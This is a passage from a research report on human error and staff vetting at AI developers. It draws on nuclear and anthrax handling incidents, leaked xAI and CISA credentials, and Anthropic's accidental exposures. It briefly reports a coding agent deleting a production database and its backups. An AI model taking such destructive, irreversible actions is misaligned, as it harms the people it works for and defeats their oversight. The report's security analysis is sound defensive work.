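This is a weighted average that puts one-seventh of the weight on certain failure and six-sevenths on *p*. When *p* is 0.10, the average is about 0.229, so 1,714 of the 7,500 errors remain. The other levels use the same method with different weights.

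| Dependence between the checker and the original worker | Formula | Chance of missing an error | Errors left per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | *p* | 10% | 750 |
| Low | (1 + 19*p*) / 20 | 14.5% | about 1,088 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*p*) / 7 | 22.9% | about 1,714 |
| High | (1 + *p*) / 2 | 55% | 4,125 |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 7,500 |

A checker's independence can matter more than her skill. The ordinary checker leaves 750 errors undetected if she is independent, while a far better checker, who would miss only 1% of errors if independent, leaves about 1,136 under moderate dependence.

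However, the formulas have a weak basis. Swain and Guttmann chose the weights because they gave believable answers, and presented them as interim values. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, point out that analysts have used them unchanged for more than forty years. In their preliminary data, from students operating a nuclear plant simulator, the weight on failure being certain ranged from about 20% to 100% across eight pairs of actions, compared with 14.3% in the moderate formula. At 20%, the illustrative company would have 2,100 errors left instead of 1,714.

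But each pair of actions had only 12 to 16 trials, and every listed pair had at least one trial in which both actions failed, which probably inflates the estimates. The data also cover successive actions by the same operator, not one person checking another.

The figure of 1,714 may be too high, because Swain and Guttmann's 10% is an estimate for checkers in ordinary plant work, who already tend to trust their colleagues. Adding moderate dependence may count that trust twice. They apply the 10% directly to an inspector who watches over a worker's shoulder. For routine checks by a conscientious person, 750 may therefore be closer to what they would have predicted.

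Many checks are not done conscientiously, though. In one reported case, an inspector at an assembly plant was supposed to look up the correct tightness for a bolt and then watch the worker's meter. Instead he asked the worker for the figure. The worker tightened the bolt while looking back at the inspector rather than at the meter, and stopped when the inspector said it was fine. The check was supposed to catch 90% of errors but in practice caught none.

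Hospitals have a similar problem with double checks on medication. Human Reliability's *checking is important for everyday life* (2024) cites a 2021 study by Westbrook and colleagues in which staff complied with mandatory double checks more than 90% of the time, but only about 1% of the checks were truly independent. Patient Safety Solutions' *Double Check on Double Checks* (2019) describes a review that found three good-quality studies of the practice. One linked double checking to fewer medication errors, one found no link, and the third reported only whether staff did the checks.

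Adding more checkers helps less than it seems. Swain and Guttmann assume that a second checker misses half of what the first one missed, which would cut 750 missed errors to 375. They advise analysts to give no credit for a third checker in routine work. A developer that requires four approvals for a change may get little more protection than it would from two.

### AI agents as checkers and as something to check

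Using a checker that fails differently from people can make a check more independent. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) argues that even a mediocre AI system can do this, and gives the example of a researcher who spots 80% of hazards working with an assistant that spots 70%. If their errors are independent, together they miss 6% of hazards (0.2 × 0.3), compared with 20% for the researcher alone. Under THERP's moderate dependence, they still miss only 8%. The numbers are hypothetical, though, and the benefit depends on the errors being only weakly related. An engineer who uses a model to write a command and then asks the same model to check it may gain much less.

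Staff at AI developers also have to check what agents do. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorted 695 publicly reported incidents into 12 kinds of failure between people and AI systems. It found that what a person can notice, stop or undo depends heavily on how much the system does between the points where the person is involved. All 12 kinds occurred both when people took part in each step and when the system worked largely alone, so more supervision does not eliminate any of them. Because the counts include only publicly reported incidents, they don't measure how common each kind of failure is.

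In Reason's terms, agents give people less time to recover from a slip. Someone who types a wrong command herself often notices when the result looks odd, but in one of these incidents a coding agent deleted a company's production database and its backups in about nine seconds. Requiring approval before each action gives the person a chance to intervene, but it relies on her to keep checking carefully. Wang and colleagues cite earlier research in which people assigned to check automated recommendations came to accept them without real scrutiny.

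Relying on agents may also increase knowledge-based mistakes. *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026), which classifies 8,356 scenarios of risk from workplace agents, warns that people stop practising the skills they would need if a reliable system failed. Agents that suggest the next step may speed this up, because workers hand over their judgement sooner. These are scenarios rather than observed losses of skill. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) also borrows from human-error research, but applies it to errors by agents, such as overlooking a critical input, rather than errors by the people supervising them.

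None of this work measures how often staff at a frontier developer make errors, or what share of those errors reviewers catch. Developers could estimate that share by planting harmless errors in changes awaiting review and counting how many the reviewers find.

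## What vetting does not prevent: handling errors by screened nuclear and laboratory staff

Nobody has published a comparison of error rates between vetted and unvetted AI staff. The nearest evidence comes from US workers who handle nuclear weapons or dangerous pathogens. The government screens both groups for trustworthiness, and both have made serious errors.

### The Personnel Reliability Program

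The US military certifies people who work directly with nuclear weapons under its Personnel Reliability Program (PRP). *Defense Nuclear Enterprise* (2017), a review by Congress's audit office, the GAO, reports 10,603 certified people at the end of 2016. Another 36,464 Air Force security staff came under a separate standard for people who carry firearms.

The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015) sets the screening rules for bomber and missile crews, maintenance staff, convoy drivers and many guards, but not for clerks and cooks without access to nuclear weapons. Before certifying anyone, an official reviews a background investigation and the candidate's personnel and medical records, then interviews the candidate in person. Investigators repeat the background check every five years. Everyone takes drug tests, and some staff in nuclear command and control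 also face random polygraph examinations, according to ClearanceJobs' *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) Explained* (2025).

The screening continues for as long as a person does the work. Supervisors must observe certified staff frequently, and staff must report anything about themselves or their colleagues that could affect reliability. The standards also apply off duty, according to Whiteman Air Force Base's *AF improves its Personnel Reliability Program*.

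An official with doubts about someone can suspend them for up to three months at a time and a year in total. Decertification requires written reasons and a second official's review, and it goes on the person's permanent record. It is automatic in some cases, including drug trafficking, the loss of a security clearance and the certifying official's loss of confidence in the person.

The Department of Defense says this vetting is meant to protect against "insider threats". Its nine categories of concern are personal conduct, mental health, money, crime, drugs, alcohol, sexual harassment and assault, security violations and misuse of computers. Candidates must also be alert and technically proficient, and an official can take someone off duty because of stress or medication. These requirements probably prevent some errors, since people who are drunk, ill or badly trained make more of them.

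The programme counts negligent security violations against a person, but an official may excuse violations that were inadvertent or resulted from poor training. This leniency is sensible when deciding whether to trust someone, but it means the programme does little to identify trustworthy people who forget steps.

### The flight from Minot to Barksdale

On 30 August 2007, a B-52 bomber flew from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale in Louisiana with six nuclear-armed cruise missiles under one wing. The crew believed all the missiles on board were inert. *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008), by the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, traces how this happened.

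Minot was removing the warheads from a group of missiles and sending the missiles to Barksdale on pylons, racks that hold six each. Munitions staff decided to replace one of the two pylons scheduled for that day with another whose parts were closer to expiry. They changed the movement plan but not the internal work documents that crews used every day. The crews therefore collected the pylon originally scheduled, which still had its warheads. A missile with a warhead looks the same from the outside as one without, so the base relied on four groups to check:

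1. The breakout crew, which opens the storage building, should have verified every missile inside before anyone did anything else. This takes about 45 minutes. The crew did not do it properly, and the convoy crew was already connecting the trailer while the check was under way.
2. The convoy crew should have verified the payload before towing the missiles away, but did not.
3. The crew chief at the aircraft should have verified it before accepting the load, but did not.
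4. The aircrew should have checked every missile on both pylons. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Nuclear Wake-Up Call*, they inspected only one pylon, and it was the one with the inert missiles.

The bomber then sat at Barksdale for nine hours before a convoy crew followed the procedure and found the warheads. The Washington Post's reconstruction in September 2007 estimated that the weapons were missing for about 36 hours, including a night on the ground at Minot, before anyone knew. The Air Force later withdrew the PRP certification of dozens of airmen, who had therefore held it when the error happened.

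The four checks were far from independent, because every group expected inert missiles and each of the last three could assume that an earlier group had checked them.

Several latent conditions made this worse. Minot had once marked inert pylons with placards and orange cones, but by 2007 it used a single sheet of paper. Some staff did not think an instruction to "verify" the payload required a physical check. The Air Force had also stopped requiring crews to record serial numbers and sign for bomber weapons at each handover, though it kept that rule for land-based missile warheads.

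The Defense Science Board blamed shortcuts that nobody above the base had properly reviewed, and a loss of attention to nuclear work since the Cold War. B-52 crews and weapons handlers typically estimated that they spent between 5% and 20% of their time on nuclear work. Inspections had missed the shortcuts, partly because some inspections required a base to prepare only one aircraft. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nuclear Inspections Lacking*, retired general Larry Welch, who led the study, told the Senate that the scope of the inspections was "too thin". To fix the procedures, the board recommended signed handovers with serial numbers, separate storage for nuclear weapons, a senior officer's approval for each movement and broader inspections, none of which involves stricter screening.

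### Taiwan, Damascus and Malmstrom

In August 2006, the US military sent Taiwan four fuse assemblies for the nose cones of nuclear missiles instead of the helicopter batteries it had ordered. The assemblies contained no nuclear material. They had been in an unclassified warehouse in Utah, and repeated inventories did not reveal that they were missing. American officials did not realise what Taiwan had received until March 2008. The Task Force on Nuclear Weapons Management, led by former defense secretary James Schlesinger, treated this error and the Minot flight as signs of the same decline in expertise and discipline. The Taiwan case is weaker evidence about screening, though, because the warehouse staff who handled the boxes probably did not need PRP certification.

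On 18 September 1980, an airman working on a Titan II missile at Damascus, Arkansas, dropped a heavy socket from his wrench. It fell down the silo, bounced and pierced a fuel tank. The missile exploded early the next morning, killing one airman, injuring 21 other people and throwing its nine-megaton warhead out of the silo. The warhead did not detonate. According to *Command and Control* (2013), the journalist Eric Schlosser's history of the accident, the airman had used a ratchet although a recent rule required a torque wrench, so the accident involved a violation as well as a slip.

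Nuclear missile officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana routinely cheated on monthly proficiency tests by sharing answers. The Air Force disclosed the cheating in January 2014, and investigators eventually implicated about 90 people, nearly half of the base's launch officers. Most could probably have passed honestly. The pass mark was 90%, but officers felt they needed 100% because commanders used the scores to decide promotions. All the officers had been certified as having integrity. Many of those who did not cheat knew about the cheating and did not report it, although the certification programme depends on such reports.

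According to GAO, two reviews later that year found that the screening programme itself was too complex and that frequent, intrusive inspections led units to concentrate on preparing for inspectors instead of making sure that people were reliable.

The Damascus accident and the cheating at Malmstrom also cast doubt on the official explanation of the Minot flight, which is that attention to the nuclear mission had declined. The Defense Science Board held that the nuclear forces had performed competently for decades before that decline, but the Damascus accident happened during the Cold War. The Board also found in 2007 that the land-based missile force was still "tightly focused", and the cheating took place in that force. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Minot Investigations* criticises the Schlesinger task force for moving beyond fixing weapons handling to promoting nuclear weapons.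 Declining attention may well have contributed to the Minot flight, but the evidence for the unsigned handovers and skipped checks is much more direct.

### Live anthrax from Dugway

US law allows laboratories to give access to the most dangerous pathogens and toxins, called select agents, only to people who pass a federal security check. The Army adds its own reliability programme, modelled on the nuclear one. Even so, staff at its Dugway Proving Ground laboratory in Utah sent out live anthrax for more than a decade, believing it was dead.

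Dugway treated anthrax spores with gamma radiation to kill them, tested a sample of each batch for survivors, issued a "death certificate" and shipped the material to laboratories developing tests and treatments. In May 2015, a commercial laboratory in Maryland found live spores in its vials. Dugway still had 33 of the 86 batches it had made since 2004, and 17 of those contained live spores, according to the U.S. Army's *AR 15-6 Investigation Report* (2015). Samples from those 17 had gone to 194 laboratories in all 50 states and nine foreign countries. GAO later put the number of shipments at 575. No one fell ill, but 31 workers took antibiotics as a precaution, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Army says failures in leadership at biodefense lab led to mishandled anthrax shipments* (2016).

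One cause was a test that could easily miss a few survivors. If a batch contains *k* live spores, evenly mixed, and the test uses up a fraction *f* of the batch, the chance of missing them all is

(1 − *f*)^*k*.

If a batch contains ten live spores and the test uses 5% of the batch, the chance that the test misses all ten is 0.95^10, or about 60%. The Army investigators pointed out that only testing the entire batch would guarantee that it was dead, and that would leave nothing to ship. They also suspected that some spores had repaired themselves after the batch passed the test, but nobody had studied this properly.

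Official reviews disagreed about how the staff had behaved. A Pentagon review in July 2015 found that they appeared to have followed their protocols correctly and that the protocols were deficient, according to Inside Defense. On that account, the shipments were mistakes in Reason's sense. The Army's investigation in December also found that staff had not always followed the rules and that some had manipulated or carelessly produced the records behind the death certificates. It described a culture of complacency going back to at least 2008 and named twelve people whom the Army should consider holding accountable, but it could not establish that any single failure had caused the shipments. The Army's account of the staff's conduct is more convincing because its investigators went to Dugway specifically to examine individual responsibility. Both reviews agree, however, that careful work would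 not necessarily have prevented the error.

The error also let the anthrax bypass the vetting system. A laboratory that holds only dead anthrax does not have to register with the government, so its staff do not need the security check. When Dugway wrongly certified live spores as dead, it could send them to people nobody had screened. The Army said that the low concentrations posed no risk to public health. But Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist and prominent critic of laboratory safety, told National Geographic (2016) that each shipment amounted to a "seed stock" of virulent anthrax, from which someone could have grown more.

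Anthropic's contractor incident was similar in this respect, since a wrong setting gave weakly vetted people access meant for a trusted group. Screening the people on an access list does not help if an error gives access to people not on it.

### Releases, losses and thefts of select agents

The latest annual report from the Federal Select Agent Program, which regulates these laboratories, lists 273 releases, nine losses and no thefts for 2024. A release means that a worker may have been exposed or that an agent escaped its primary containment. None of the releases caused illness. Eight of the nine losses were record-keeping errors, such as staff using up or destroying a sample without updating the inventory. In the ninth case, the laboratory recovered what it had lost.

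The 273 releases should not all be attributed to screened staff, because unregistered laboratories reported 190 of them. These are mostly places that test samples from patients and animals, where staff often handle a sample before anyone knows that it contains a select agent. Registered laboratories reported the other 83, or about nine per 1,000 approved people, based on the 8,902 people approved at the end of the year.

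These figures can't show whether screening reduces error, because the unregistered laboratories do different work and nobody knows how many people work in them. The security check is an electronic search of records, intended to exclude people who might use an agent unlawfully. In 2024 the programme granted 4,210 approvals and barred 18 people. The reasons were unlawful presence in the country, criminal convictions or charges, drug use and a legal finding about mental health, and none concerned skill or past accidents.

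The pattern was similar in 2019, when official reports to Congress quoted by the campaign group Judicial Watch listed 219 releases, 13 losses and no thefts. Another breakdown in the same account attributes 138 of 193 releases to people handling agents outside a safety cabinet or similar equipment. A laboratory can reduce such releases by changing how it handles samples, but a criminal records check would have little effect on them.

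The absence of reported thefts is consistent with effective screening, but it could also mean that few people try to steal pathogens or that a theft can be mistaken for a record-keeping error. The lack of reports also does not rule out deliberate misuse by an approved scientist, which is how the FBI explained the anthrax letters of 2001.

### Why no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident

A defender of vetting could reply that no accident with a nuclear weapon has ever caused a nuclear explosion. The Pentagon has acknowledged that 32 serious accidents with nuclear weapons occurred between 1950 and 1980, including crashes, fires and lost bombs, and some of them scattered radioactive material.

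This record is reassuring, but 32 accidents are too few to prove that the risk was small. If each accident had the same independent chance *p* of causing a nuclear detonation, the chance of seeing none would be (1 − *p*)^32. That stays above 5% until *p* reaches about 9%, so the record alone can't rule out a risk of several percent per accident. The evidence is weaker still because some of the weapons had no nuclear core installed and could not have produced a nuclear explosion.

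Engineering probably deserves most of the credit for preventing nuclear detonations in these accidents. Designers arranged the explosives so that a fire or a blow at one point should not start a nuclear reaction. They added switches that close only under conditions such as the acceleration of a real launch, and later added components that fail in a fire before the firing circuit can work. Since 1968, the US design standard has required the chance of a nuclear detonation in an accident to be less than one in a million. Older weapons had less protection. When a B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, in 1961, it dropped two hydrogen bombs, and a safety specialist at Sandia, a US weapons laboratory, later concluded that a single low-voltage switch had stopped one of them from detonating. The crew's reliability made no difference once the aircraft had broken up. Screening may deserve more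 credit for the absence of any deliberate unauthorised detonation, since preventing one is closer to its purpose.

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that even with good engineering, serious accidents are inevitable in systems that combine interactive complexity and tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that parts interact in ways operators can't foresee, and tight coupling means that events follow one another too quickly for anyone to step in. Extra safety devices can make matters worse, because they add more parts that interact.

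Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control and found that training, backups and a strong safety culture can keep accidents very rare. The political scientist Scott Sagan tested this idea against the history of US nuclear forces in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He expected the nuclear record to support their view, but he found a long series of close calls. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard in Minnesota shot at an intruder that was probably a bear and raised the alarm. Faulty wiring at an airfield in Wisconsin turned that alarm into an order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off, and an officer had to stop them on the runway.

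Sagan later identified three ways backups can fail to improve safety. Backups can share a hidden cause of failure, people can neglect their own checks because they expect others to catch problems, and managers who feel safer can take greater risks. The first two describe the Minot flight well.

La Porte and Rochlin replied in 1994 that they had never claimed accidents could be eliminated, only that some organisations do much better than Perrow's theory suggests. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins argued in 1999 that Perrow had defined complexity and coupling too vaguely to measure, and that the theory explains only a small number of accidents. The theory is also hard to refute, since its supporters can always say that a safe system has not run long enough to have an accident.

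These criticisms are persuasive. Perrow's theory fits Damascus fairly well, because the leak left crews little time and they did not fully understand what was happening in the silo. It fits Minot badly, because the steps there were simple and slow, and any one of four groups could have stopped the error by looking closely at the missiles. Sagan's narrower point about backups is better supported and more useful, since an organisation can act on it without first deciding whether accidents are inevitable.

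### How far the comparison carries to AI staff

The incidents at Minot, Damascus and Dugway show that even when staff have passed screening far stricter than a background check, several groups in a row can still fail through error. AI developers screen their staff less than the military does, so they have even less reason to expect vetting to prevent errors. The incidents are famous because they went wrong, so they can't provide an error rate that would apply to an AI developer. They also can't show that screening has no effect on error, since nobody ran the same operations with unscreened staff.

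Changing tools probably make handling errors more likely at AI developers. Minot's crews had a checklist that would have worked if they had followed it, but a team running a new model may not have one. However, much of the trouble at Minot came from years of uneventful repetition, which may be less of a problem where the work keeps changing. AI developers can also use software to check a model's identity and destination every time someone moves it, which avoids the lapses that occur when people get bored or assume that a colleague has already looked.

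The harm from an error also depends on whether anyone can undo it. The Barksdale crew found all six warheads, and the Air Force took them back. The recipients of Dugway's anthrax could destroy their vials, but if anyone had grown more from one, the Army could not have known how much existed. A leaked model is more like the anthrax, because people can copy the file any number of times.

Nuclear weapons also have safety devices that keep working when their handlers make mistakes. The nearest equivalents for an AI model are its refusal training and its classifiers. Neither is as dependable as the weapons' design standard requires, and staff who use a model with reduced safeguards may work without either.

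## Leaked keys that open private models

An employee who accidentally publishes an API key can let strangers use an unreleased model. Anyone who copies the key gets the employee's access without any vetting.

A leaked key lets its holder send prompts to the model and read the answers, but the weights stay on the developer's servers. It is less serious than a leaked model file because the developer can end the access by cancelling the key. Until then, a stranger can use whatever abilities the model has and look for traces of confidential training data in its answers. If the developer has exempted the account from the model's filters, the stranger gets the exemption too.

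### The two xAI leaks

In early 2025, a member of the technical staff at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published a key in a repository on the code-sharing site GitHub. KrebsOnSecurity (2025), journalist Brian Krebs's news site, reported that the key opened at least 60 private or fine-tuned models. GitGuardian, a security company that scans public code for leaked credentials, had tested what the key could reach. The models included grok-2.5V (apparently an unreleased version of xAI's chatbot Grok), a research version of the same model, and a private model called grok-spacex-2024-11-04. GitGuardian thought xAI had trained some of the models on data from SpaceX and Tesla, two of Musk's other companies.

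GitGuardian's automated system alerted the employee on 2 March. On 30 April the key still worked, so GitGuardian contacted xAI's security team. The team told GitGuardian to file a report through the company's bug bounty programme, which handles flaws that outsiders find, but a few hours later the repository was gone. xAI did not respond to Krebs, so outsiders do not know whether anyone misused the key.

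GitGuardian's marketing chief told Krebs that an attacker could use such access to tweak a model or plant code in xAI's supply chain. That probably overstates the danger, since nothing in the report shows that the key allowed anything beyond querying the models.

On 13 July 2025, Marko Elez, a staff member at the US government's Department of Government Efficiency, published a script called agent.py that contained another xAI key. He had worked for several of Musk's companies. According to KrebsOnSecurity (2025), the key gave access to at least 52 models, including grok-4-0709, which was four days old. Philippe Caturegli, a security consultant who had also publicised the first leak, emailed Elez. The repository soon disappeared, but the key kept working.

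Caturegli saw the second leak as evidence of "a broken security culture". Two leaks by people at different organisations are weak evidence for that. But xAI had more than ten weeks after GitGuardian contacted it to limit what its keys could access, and the key leaked in July still gave access to almost as many models as the first.

### What goes wrong at each stage

Developers save changes to a project as "commits", which stay in the project's history even if someone later edits the changed files. Something can go wrong with a key at any of six stages.

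| Stage | What goes wrong | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Issue | The key opens more than the work requires and never expires | A long list of models it can reach and no expiry date |
| Pasting | Someone puts the key directly into a script or settings file | A readable key in a file, ticket or chat message |
| Commit | The key enters the project's permanent history | A scanner flags it, if the scanner knows the format |
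| Publication | The repository is public, or becomes public later | Strangers' programs try the key |
| Report | The warning goes to someone who does not read it or cannot act on it | No reply, and the key stays active |
| Revocation | Someone deletes the file but does not cancel the key | The key still works |

In late 2025, malware called Shai-Hulud 2 collected credentials from thousands of computers used for software development. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) analysed the credentials taken from 6,943 of these computers and found that each working one appeared in about eight places on the same machine. A coding agent running on such a machine could also find and use them.

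People also seem to take less care with credentials in repositories they expect to stay private. GitGuardian found at least one credential in 32.2% of the internal repositories it monitored, compared with 5.6% of public ones. If a company later makes an internal repository public, it also publishes any keys left in the history.

### GitGuardian's count

The same GitGuardian report counts 28.65 million new secrets (keys, passwords and similar credentials) in public GitHub commits in 2025, up 34% on 2024. Of these, 1,275,105 were for AI services, up 81%. GitGuardian searches for known credential formats and uses machine learning to help identify credentials that don't follow one. The company sells this kind of scanning, so it benefits from alarming totals.

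The totals also depend heavily on method. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2025* (2025) counted 23.8 million secrets for 2024, but the company later improved its filter for false alarms and cut that figure to about 21 million. GitHub puts the number for that year at more than 39 million. Many of these secrets may not work. GitGuardian found 24,008 in files that connect AI models to outside tools, but could confirm only 2,117 as working.

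Public commits grew by about 43% while leaked secrets grew by 34%, so the number of secrets per commit fell by about 6%. The increase in leaked secrets therefore does not show that developers became more careless. Secrets for AI services grew faster than commits, but more people were using those services, and GitGuardian had added many new detectors for them.

GitGuardian also reports that the leak rate for commits made with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, averaged 3.2% over the year, against 1.5% for all public commits. The Claude Code rate peaked at 31 secrets per 1,000 commits in August and fell to 13 by December, about the same as for people working without it. Its commits were also about twice as long for much of the year, which could explain much of the gap. The 3.2% figure is therefore poor evidence that today's coding agents leak more keys than people do.

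### How quickly strangers find a key

GitHub publishes a live feed of changes to public repositories, and both criminals and security companies monitor it. Truffle Security's *Leaked and Still Live* describes a small test by another company that sells scanning tools. That company planted decoy Amazon cloud keys in three public repositories, one each on GitHub, GitLab and Bitbucket. Within an hour, there were 43 attempts to use the GitHub key and two to use the GitLab key. Nobody tried the Bitbucket key in 48 hours.

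Some of those attempts probably came from researchers. Amazon keys are also an obvious target because they can give access to computing power and data. Fewer scanners may have been looking for xAI keys in March 2025. Still, the xAI key was on GitHub for 59 days, long enough that xAI should have assumed someone had copied it.

### Why alerting the employee failed

Nobody has published the xAI employee's reasons for not acting. The alert may have gone unread, since GitGuardian emails these warnings to whoever made the commit and sent 2.5 million of them in 2025. An unexpected email about a leaked password also looks a lot like phishing. Even someone who reads it may not know how to cancel the key, may lack permission to, or may be too embarrassed to tell a colleague who can.

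The process depended on one person, who had made the error and presumably had not noticed it. xAI's security team was in a better position to act, but GitGuardian did not contact it until day 59.

Contacting whoever issued a leaked credential can work much better than contacting the organisation it belongs to. In research with Google, GitGuardian found leaked private keys for the certificates that prove a website's identity. It sent more than 4,000 emails to 600 affected organisations, and fewer than 10% responded. It then contacted the authorities that had issued the certificates, and they revoked all of them.

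People who do respond often take down the exposed file but leave the key active. Leon, in *74% of publicly leaked keys are never revoked*, followed 10,000 working credentials on GitHub for 31 days in 2023. At the end of that period 74% still worked, which is a weaker result than the title claims. When developers took down the file, the credential remained valid in more than half of cases, as it did in the Elez leak. Those who revoked a key mostly did so within three days.

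Giving owners more time does not seem to get many more leaked keys cancelled. Truffle Security told users and service providers about more than 22,000 working secrets on GitLab and Bitbucket, and 80.9% still worked six months later. GitGuardian retested credentials it had confirmed as valid in 2022 and found that 64% still worked in January 2026. Public repositories include many hobby and student projects, so companies may do better than these figures suggest. But companies also have a reason to hesitate before cancelling a key, because doing so can break every program that relies on it.

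### The CISA contractor

Security expertise does not prevent these errors. In November 2025, a contractor working for CISA, the agency that publishes US guidance on insider threats, created a public GitHub repository called "Private-CISA". According to KrebsOnSecurity (2026), it exposed administrator credentials for three government cloud accounts and passwords for dozens of internal systems. The contractor had turned off the GitHub setting that blocks uploads of credentials. Krebs added in a comment under the article that the repository contained the contractor's certificates from about a dozen security courses.

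CISA says he copied the files to build cloud infrastructure on his own. Caturegli suspects he was synchronising a work laptop with a home computer. Either way, the motive was probably convenience. The repository's name suggests he may have thought it was private. That would be a mistake in Reason's sense, but turning off the block looks more like a violation.

By 13 May 2026, GitGuardian's automated system had sent nine warning emails. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reports that CISA ignored them, but GitGuardian's *How we got a CISA GitHub leak taken down in 26 hours* (2026) says they went to the person who made the commits. If all nine went to one person, they were not independent chances to catch the error. On 14 May a GitGuardian researcher reported the leak through an official portal and got only an automatic acknowledgment. He then contacted Krebs and others, and the repository went offline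 the next day.

The cloud keys worked for another 48 hours. In *CISA's Leaked Admin GitHub Token Remained Live 2 Days After Krebs Reported*, Ayrey of Truffle Security tested another key, which controlled the settings of all the code repositories in one of CISA's GitHub organisations, and found that it still worked on 20 May. Ayrey counted at least ten different procedures for replacing the leaked credentials, involving six or more suppliers. CISA later admitted that it had no plan for a GitHub or cloud leak and had to write one during the response.

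CISA also said its logs showed that nobody had used the credentials outside its own environments. But Caturegli and Ayrey both say they logged in with leaked keys to check them, so CISA may have meant only that it found no hostile use.

### Remedies in order of effect

The most effective remedy is to issue keys that expire quickly and give access to very little, because this limits the harm even if every later safeguard fails. If the xAI employee's key had lasted 24 hours and opened one model, a stranger could have used that model for a day at most. Instead, the key opened at least 60 models for at least 59 days. GitGuardian recommends systems in which a program proves its identity and receives a short-lived credential each time it needs one, so that nobody has a permanent key to leak.

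Credentials that expire make work depend on the system that issues them, and a fault in that system can stop everyone from working. Expiry alone is also not enough to protect a dangerous model, since strangers tried Truffle Security's decoy key 43 times in an hour. For internal models, a developer can also accept keys only from its own network, which would make a copied key useless to most outsiders.

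Blocking at commit can prevent a leak entirely, but only if the software recognises the key. GitHub announced in *Secret Protection expands default pattern support and adds additional validators* (August 2025) that its blocking feature now covered xAI keys, five months after GitGuardian first warned the employee. New AI companies often face a similar delay. GitGuardian found 113,000 leaked keys for the Chinese developer DeepSeek in 2025, and GitHub did not announce a pattern for them until October. A developer that uses its own key format internally has to add the pattern itself.

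Users can also turn the block off, as the CISA contractor did. An employer can forbid this in its own repositories, but not in an employee's personal account. CISA now uses security software on staff computers to restrict uploads to public repositories. Adam Boileau, a security podcaster quoted by KrebsOnSecurity (2026), was therefore too pessimistic when he concluded that "this is a thing you can't solve with a technical control". A determined thief might get around this software, but someone who only wants to work from home is less likely to try.

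Automatic revocation ranks third because it starts only after the key has leaked, though it can be very fast. In a Truffle Security demonstration, software found a GitHub access key and cancelled it 12 seconds after upload. The company estimates that scanners take about five minutes to find a key. GitHub also passes some leaked keys directly to the companies that issued them. Truffle Security found that Amazon keys leaked on GitHub were about four times as likely to be revoked as those leaked on GitLab or Bitbucket, and it credits this arrangement for the difference.

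AI developers issue the keys to their own models, so they can search public code for leaked keys and revoke them automatically, without waiting for a supplier or the employee. Revoking a key to an unreleased model might interrupt an experiment, but it would not cut off paying customers. The developer can then email the employee to explain why the key stopped working and how to get a new one.

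## Accidental publication of unreleased models and source code

Once strangers have downloaded a leaked file, the developer can't revoke it as it could a leaked key. Employees sometimes publish such files without noticing, through a website or a software release. A similar error can expose an unreleased model to the public. The consequences depend on what gets out, and the table lists four possibilities from least to most serious.

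| What becomes public | What outsiders can do with it | Accidental cases | Can the developer undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information about a model | Learn that it exists and what it can do | Anthropic's draft announcement of Claude Mythos, March 2026 | No, but it soon goes out of date |
| Source code around a model | Study its safeguards and copy the design | Anthropic's Claude Code, March 2026 | No |
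| Access to a model | Use its abilities | OpenAI's o1, November 2024 | Yes, by closing the access |
| Weights | Run the model indefinitely and train away its refusals | Neither Anthropic incident exposed any | No |

### The Mythos draft

Nearly 3,000 unpublished files linked to Anthropic's blog were open to anyone on the internet until 26 March 2026, according to *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026). Roy Paz, of the security company LayerX, and Alexandre Pauwels, a Cambridge cybersecurity researcher, had found them separately. Many were unused images, banners and logos, but the files also included a document about a private retreat for European chief executives, a file whose title mentioned an employee's parental leave, and a draft announcement of Claude Mythos.

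In the draft, Anthropic called the model "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities" and planned to give cyber defenders early access. After Fortune told Anthropic about the files, the company closed public access to them and confirmed that it was testing the model.

Anthropic blamed "human error" in configuring its content management system, the software that runs the blog. Nolan explains that the system makes each upload public and typically gives it a web address, unless the user changes a setting. This default made the error harmful and hard to notice, since everything looks normal when an employee forgets to change the setting. If uploads had been private by default, the same mistake would have left a picture missing from a web page, and someone would soon have fixed it.

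Forgetfulness alone probably does not explain the number of exposed files. Swain and Guttmann's handbook gives a general error rate of 0.3%. If staff had known about the setting and forgotten it at that rate, 3,000 exposed files would imply a million uploads, which is implausible for a company blog. More likely, staff did not know about the setting, or ignored it because most of the images were meant for publication. Reminding them to be careful would not have helped much if they believed unpublished files were private.

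### The Claude Code release

Five days later, Anthropic published the source code of Claude Code, its coding agent. It runs on the user's computer and contains the software around the model, including the model's instructions, tools and permission checks. Anthropic distributes it through npm, a public registry of software packages.

Programmers write this kind of software in many readable files, with comments and descriptive names. Before release, a tool called a bundler combines the files, removes the comments and shortens the names, so a function called "checkPermission" might become "a". The program still works, but its code is much harder to read.

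A source map is a debugging file that reverses this. For each position in the bundle, it records the original file, line and name, so an error report can point to a readable line of code. Many source maps also include the full text of the original files, which a short script can extract in seconds. Others record only positions or point to source code stored elsewhere. Penligent, a security company, notes that the danger depends on which of these a map contains.

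Version 2.1.88 of Claude Code, released on 31 March, included a 59.8 MB source map. According to Trend Micro's *Weaponizing Trust Signals*, the map contained about 512,000 lines of original source code in some 1,900 files. InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* says the map pointed to a publicly downloadable archive on Anthropic's cloud storage. Both accounts may be right. If InfoQ is right about the archive, Anthropic made a second error by leaving that storage open, and withdrawing the npm package would not have closed it.

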